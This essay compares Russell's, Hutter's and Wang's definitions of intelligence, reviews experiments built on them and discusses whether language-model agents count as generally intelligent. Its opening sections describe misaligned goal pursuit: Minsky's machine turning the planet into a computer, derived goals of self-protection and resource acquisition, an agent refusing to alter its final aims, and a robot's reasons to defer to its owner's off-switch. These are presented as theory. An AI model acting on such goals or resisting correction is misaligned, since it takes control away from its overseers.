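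Russell regards giving a machine the wrong goal as the main risk from advanced AI. He compares it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and cites Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Marvin Minsky's example was a machine that sets out to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and turns the whole planet into a computer.

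In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell criticises his field's standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case is true and would stop a bad plan, letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by asking.

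This reason to defer depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, asking is worth 2, no more than going ahead. The robot also has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain of what the owner wants.

The proposal changes what designers should build, but not the definition of intelligence. Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and beneficial to the extent that they can be expected to achieve ours. Bounded optimality can accommodate the change without a new formula. The designer can treat owners with different preferences as different environments, give each a probability, and look for the program with the highest expected utility. That program will often ask its owner what they prefer.

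Wang thinks that even a perfectly stated goal would not be enough. A system may adopt goal B as a step towards goal A, then find that achieving B makes A impossible. Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, accepts that a system will probably derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, but thinks these are dangerous only if they override its other goals. He therefore puts more weight on the system's experience and on balance among its goals. This is a reasonable account of how most people stay out of trouble, but he also says that one goal may dominate at any moment, and he does not guarantee that this goal will be harmless.

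### Revising one's aims

Minsky's machine could be extremely intelligent by Russell's or Hutter's definition, although it never evaluates whether the digits are worth having. Some critics think that intelligence includes the ability to reconsider one's aims. In the philosophy thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan argues that good performance can come from luck or blind routine, as when an investor in a vegetative state gets rich because house prices rise. Guan instead defines intelligence as the ability to add and adjust motivations when actions don't turn out as expected.

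Wang makes a related argument about what he calls "goal alienation". NARS doesn't permanently tie a derived goal to the goal it came from, so the derived goal can outlive its original purpose. The same thing happens when people keep playing a game for fun after their first reason for playing has gone. Wang thinks this is inevitable in any intelligent system, and that banning it would mean banning intelligence.

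The usual reply is that a definition based on rationality is meant to leave open which goals are good. *Universal Intelligence* states that a definition should not be limited to any particular set of goals. Playing chess to lose can take as much skill as playing to win, especially against an opponent who is also trying to lose. Wang agrees on this point. He calls intelligence morally neutral and says a system's values depend on its original goals and its experience.

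The reply also allows a good deal of revision. An agent that drops a plan after learning it won't work is changing an intermediate aim, and its agent function already covers this. Wang's best argument for letting derived goals outlive their purpose is that they may be useful again and that tracking every goal's origin takes too much time and memory. A bounded-optimal program might keep old goals for the same reasons.

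The disagreement is therefore about final aims. Hibbard argues that, under some common assumptions, an agent that maximises a utility function will never choose to change that function. A stamp collector would refuse a pill that made them prefer coins, because taking it would lead to fewer stamps. Guan might see such an agent as rigid rather than intelligent.

But a system that changed its final aims at random every hour would not be more intelligent as a result, so this objection needs a standard for good revision. Guan's standard is control, meaning that actions turn out as the agent expects. A singer who aims for C and produces B can gain control by practising until the note is right. Guan also counts changing the expectation as a way to adapt, so the singer could instead gain control by settling for B. Calling that a failure requires a judgement that C was the better note to sing, and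 definitions based on rationality leave that judgement to whoever sets the goal.

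## What systems built on these ideas have shown

Wang judges a definition partly by its fruitfulness, or how well it guides research. A working system counts in a definition's favour if the definition led its designers to something they would otherwise have missed, as Russell and Subramanian's theory did for the mail sorter. Success alone counts for less, because a program can do well for reasons unrelated to the definition. A program's failure may only mean that its designers approximated the ideal badly.

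### AIXI on a workstation

AIXI weighs every program and considers every possible future, so a practical version has to limit both. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built one in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). Their agent replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. Smaller trees get more weight, just as shorter programs do in AIXI. The agent also samples only some of the possible futures. During learning, it simulated 500 possible continuations before each planned move, none longer than 12 cycles. An agent that looks so few steps ahead has little reason to explore, so Veness and colleagues also made it sometimes act at random, less often as it learned.

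They tested the agent on nine problems without telling it the rules. It matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever they compared them. The table shows four of the problems. The last column gives the result with a simpler planner, which tries each action and then continues at random.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Seconds per move | Reward per cycle | Reward with the simpler planner |
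|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Tiger, with a chair | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger problem, listening until one door leads the other by two growls averages about 1.08 points per cycle, so the agent played about as well as possible. In the version with a chair, the agent has to sit to listen and stand to open a door. That version was the only problem where the simpler planner failed badly, which suggests that most of the others tested learning more than planning.

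The hardest problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent perceives only nearby walls, the smell of food, and whatever is in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill, which makes the ghosts vulnerable, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Each cycle takes 26 bits to record and the trees use only about the last 96 bits, so the agent could use only about the last four cycles to predict the next one. It also planned only four cycles ahead, and these limits probably explain its erratic movement in the corridors.

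This is good evidence that Hutter's definition is useful for designing agents, because the designers used the AIXI equation to identify which two parts to approximate. But an agent limited to short suffix trees can't learn most computable environments, so the evidence for universal intelligence is weak.

### Networks trained on random programs

Later work at Google DeepMind, also with Hutter, considered a much wider range of programs but left out actions. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the universal prior.

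Their method relies on a fact about training. Suppose a designer repeatedly draws a program at random, runs it, and trains a network to predict each symbol of the output from the earlier ones. The network that predicts best on average weights each program by its prior probability and by how well it fits the output so far. If coin tosses determine the programs, this network predicts with the universal prior.

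The programs used a language with seven instructions, and each ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for this data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a loose benchmark based on the length of the program behind each output. Every type of network beat it, and larger networks did better. In a separate test on simpler data with a known optimal predictor, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) performed as well as that predictor.

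Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But Transformers did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. An ideal universal predictor would not have this problem, and Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their networks are universal.

In October 2026, Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much an imperfect network can lose. Suppose its average loss in training is at most η bits above the best possible. In an environment with prior weight w, its total squared prediction error over all time is at most about

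1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

If η is 0.01, this limit is about 6 for an environment with a weight of 1/32. For an environment with a weight of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰), it is about 11,500, compared with 22 if training were perfect. It is this high because a network can predict badly after an opening that is rare in training without adding much to its average loss. In an environment that always starts with that opening, the network will make those bad predictions every time.

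Li and Teng proved that, for infinitely many environments, some network comes within a constant factor of the limit. However, if we average errors across environments using their prior weights, imperfect training raises the average by only an amount proportional to η. Legg and Hutter's measure averages the same way, so an agent could score highly and still fail badly in many rare environments.

### NARS against reinforcement learning

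The main tests of Wang's approach use OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS that Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse designed for practical use. *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, 2023) compares ONA with Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state. An earlier comparison on three simple games found similar success rates, with steadier results from ONA.

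Beikmohammadi and Magnússon compared Q-learning with ONA on seven tasks, running each system ten times per task for 100,000 steps per run. Q-learning did better at walking beside a cliff, driving a simulated taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better on four versions of a task about crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole. In two of these versions the ice was slippery, so only a third of moves went in the intended direction. ONA still learned to cross, but Q-learning did not succeed reliably.

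Each system had a disadvantage in the comparison. ONA received a signal only when it finished a task, while Q-learning also received other rewards and penalties, such as the penalty for falling off the cliff. But Q-learning used a learning rate of 0.7, so each new outcome replaced 70% of the old estimate. On slippery ice, one unlucky slide could erase most of what the table had recorded about a good move. ONA weighs new evidence against all the evidence it already has, as in the raven example. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon chose the learning rate that worked best on average across the tasks, and they acknowledge that other settings might help on the ice. Even so, ONA needs less tuning, which is an advantage for a system that has to be open to any task.

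Wang thinks a test of intelligence should measure how performance changes with experience. *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to this. ONA and four reinforcement learners had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Once a learner had mastered the task, the experimenters swapped the left and right controls, and later swapped them back. This resembles sending the Paris robot to London and then home.

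Every learner's performance collapsed after the first swap. When the original controls returned, only ONA got back to its original level, which suggests it had kept what it learned at the start. But Eberding and colleagues ran ONA only five times, compared with 30 for most of the others, and simplified its percepts by dividing each measurement into four ranges. Two of the reinforcement learners reached the target faster after each swap, so they too had some ability to adapt.

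Recent work on NARS has focused on making it easier to use. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a simpler language for programming NARS agents. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates reasoning problems from ordinary language into Narsese, the language NARS uses, and runs them in ONA. It keeps a problem only if ONA gives the expected answer. This ensures that the translations work, but the resulting benchmark can't measure how often ONA reasons correctly, because it leaves out the failures.

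In the NARS experiments, a system built on Wang's assumptions learned small tasks and coped with change. This doesn't show that his principle is enough for general intelligence, and none of these comparisons included a language model.

### Learning how long to compute

Designers of large AI systems train models to decide how much to compute before answering. This is part of the problem of finding Russell's bounded-optimal program, though designers don't search for that program directly.

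An early example is Alex Graves's 2016 paper *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Graves let a network repeat its calculation on each input until it produced a stop signal, and added a small penalty for every repetition during training. The method greatly improved performance on artificial tasks such as addition and sorting. It made little difference to predicting text from Wikipedia, although the network did spend more steps where the next character was hard to predict, such as at the ends of words.

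Today's reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. A network does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more. How much it should write depends on what the time is worth. In the invented example below, a correct answer is worth 1 point.

| Words of working | Chance of a correct answer | Score if 1,000 words cost 0.05 | Score if 1,000 words cost 0.01 |
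|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 4,000 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The best program stops after 1,000 words if computation is expensive and continues to 4,000 if it is cheap. It should also write less for easy questions. The 2026 experiments on metareasoning found that current models are poor at adjusting their length in this way. Under Russell's definition, this is a defect even in a model that gets most answers right, which suggests the definition is useful. However, designers could have reached the same conclusion from the cost of electricity.

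### The history of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Its percepts are the messages and tool results it receives, and its actions are the text it writes and the tools it calls. The model's input is its context, which contains recent percepts and the agent's own recent outputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so past actions can't be worked out from the percepts alone, and the history has to include them, as Hutter's does.

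Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. The model is then a fixed mapping from contexts to probabilities for the next word. It can still learn from experience, because the context contains some of that experience. The same model can answer "look right first" when its context contains the London robot's record of ten crossings, and "look left first" when it contains the Paris record. Li and Teng describe this as training a procedure for adapting, which then works through the model's memory without changing its parameters.

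What the model learns in this way is lost when the context is cleared, unless the agent saves it. Many agents keep notes in files and read them later, so their actions can depend on events from months ago, but only on what they wrote down and later looked up.

Whether the training data belongs to the history depends on when the agent's life begins. If it begins when a company releases the model, the training data is the source of the agent's prior knowledge, as evolution is for a bee. If it begins at the start of training, the history includes all the text the model trained on, the agent program includes the training algorithm, and the released model is one stage in the agent's life.

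### How each standard would rate such an agent

These systems can now do a broad range of tasks, and Genewein and colleagues list several recent results. AI systems proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down in finite time. They also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, with a computer-checked version of the proof. They translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and they found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

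A program is bounded-optimal, in Russell's sense, if no better program could run on the same machine. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to run an openly available model of a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a new model can match a two-year-old one with about a ninth of the computation. If the machine could have done anything useful with the computation saved, the old model was not bounded-optimal. The same will be true of today's models if the trend continues, but the trend does not measure how far they are from the best possible program.

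An agent with fixed parameters has a definite score on Legg and Hutter's measure once someone chooses a reference machine, but nobody can calculate it. Success at so many different tasks suggests a high score. However, the measure gives most weight to environments with short descriptions, and Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that random programs need not produce the tasks people care about. A model's score might depend more on how it handles simple artificial environments, like the one that rewards alternating between two actions, than on whether it can prove theorems.

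In *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), Wang accepted that ChatGPT was relevant to general AI in the behavioural sense, but not in his own. He argued that ChatGPT "does not solve problems, but summarizes people's solutions to problems", and that such systems would probably be of little use for problems beyond the current human consensus. The proofs of 2026 show that this prediction was wrong.

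His objection to how the models work does not depend on that prediction. In an April 2025 talk, *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, Wang accepted that language models solve many reasoning problems, but said they do so without a reasoning mechanism in the traditional sense. NARS has built-in rules of inference that apply to any subject. A language model can learn such a rule, but in Wang's view it stores the rule the same way it stores a fact about lightning and thunder, so it may not apply the rule reliably. He thinks language models could still be useful to NARS as a source of knowledge and a way to communicate with people.

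Wang's distinction between skill and intelligence gives a more favourable result. In Wang's 2022 account, most machine learning improves a system until it settles into a fixed mapping and stops improving. This describes a model that forgets every conversation, but not an agent that keeps useful notes and gets better at its job over several months. Such an agent is finite, accepts almost any task that can be put into words, and often has to act before it has all the relevant information. It therefore seems to partly meet the wording of Wang's definition, even if he would reject the way it reasons.

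### Whether general intelligence has arrived

In a commentary published in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that machines already have general intelligence. They define it informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. People infer each other's intelligence from behaviour without looking inside their heads, and the four argue that we should judge machines the same way. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main arguments, along with replies from philosophers.

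The commentary answers the objection that language models need far more data than children do by comparing two chess masters who reached the same level, one in ten years and the other in one. It concludes that they are equally good players. Wang, who separates skill from intelligence, could agree and still call the faster learner more intelligent.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises Block's objection about lookup tables. The objection to the definition is fair, but it gives little reason to doubt the systems, since Shieber's calculation implies that a language model can't be such a table. Maudlin replies that an unintelligent system needn't be as large as the table, and cites language models as examples. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

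Other critics say that general intelligence requires a system to form its own goals. The commentary replies that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. This is consistent with all three definitions, since none requires a system to choose its original goals. Wang expects an intelligent system to derive further goals, and a language-model agent does this when it breaks a user's request into steps.

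None of the three definitions includes a threshold for general intelligence, so they can't confirm or refute the commentary's conclusion. The commentary says any exact threshold is arbitrary. Its case is strong if "general intelligence" means competence across most human intellectual tasks, but that case concerns what systems can do, not which principle explains it.

Hutter's theory also can't predict how quickly machines will improve. AIXI's equation has no term for computing power. Genewein and colleagues call AIXI's end of the scale well understood, but they base their forecasts on trends. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by about 1.5 times, spending on hardware by 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms by 3 times. Together, these give a roughly tenfold annual increase in effective computing power. They say this growth could produce linear or exponential gains in ability,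 or anything in between.
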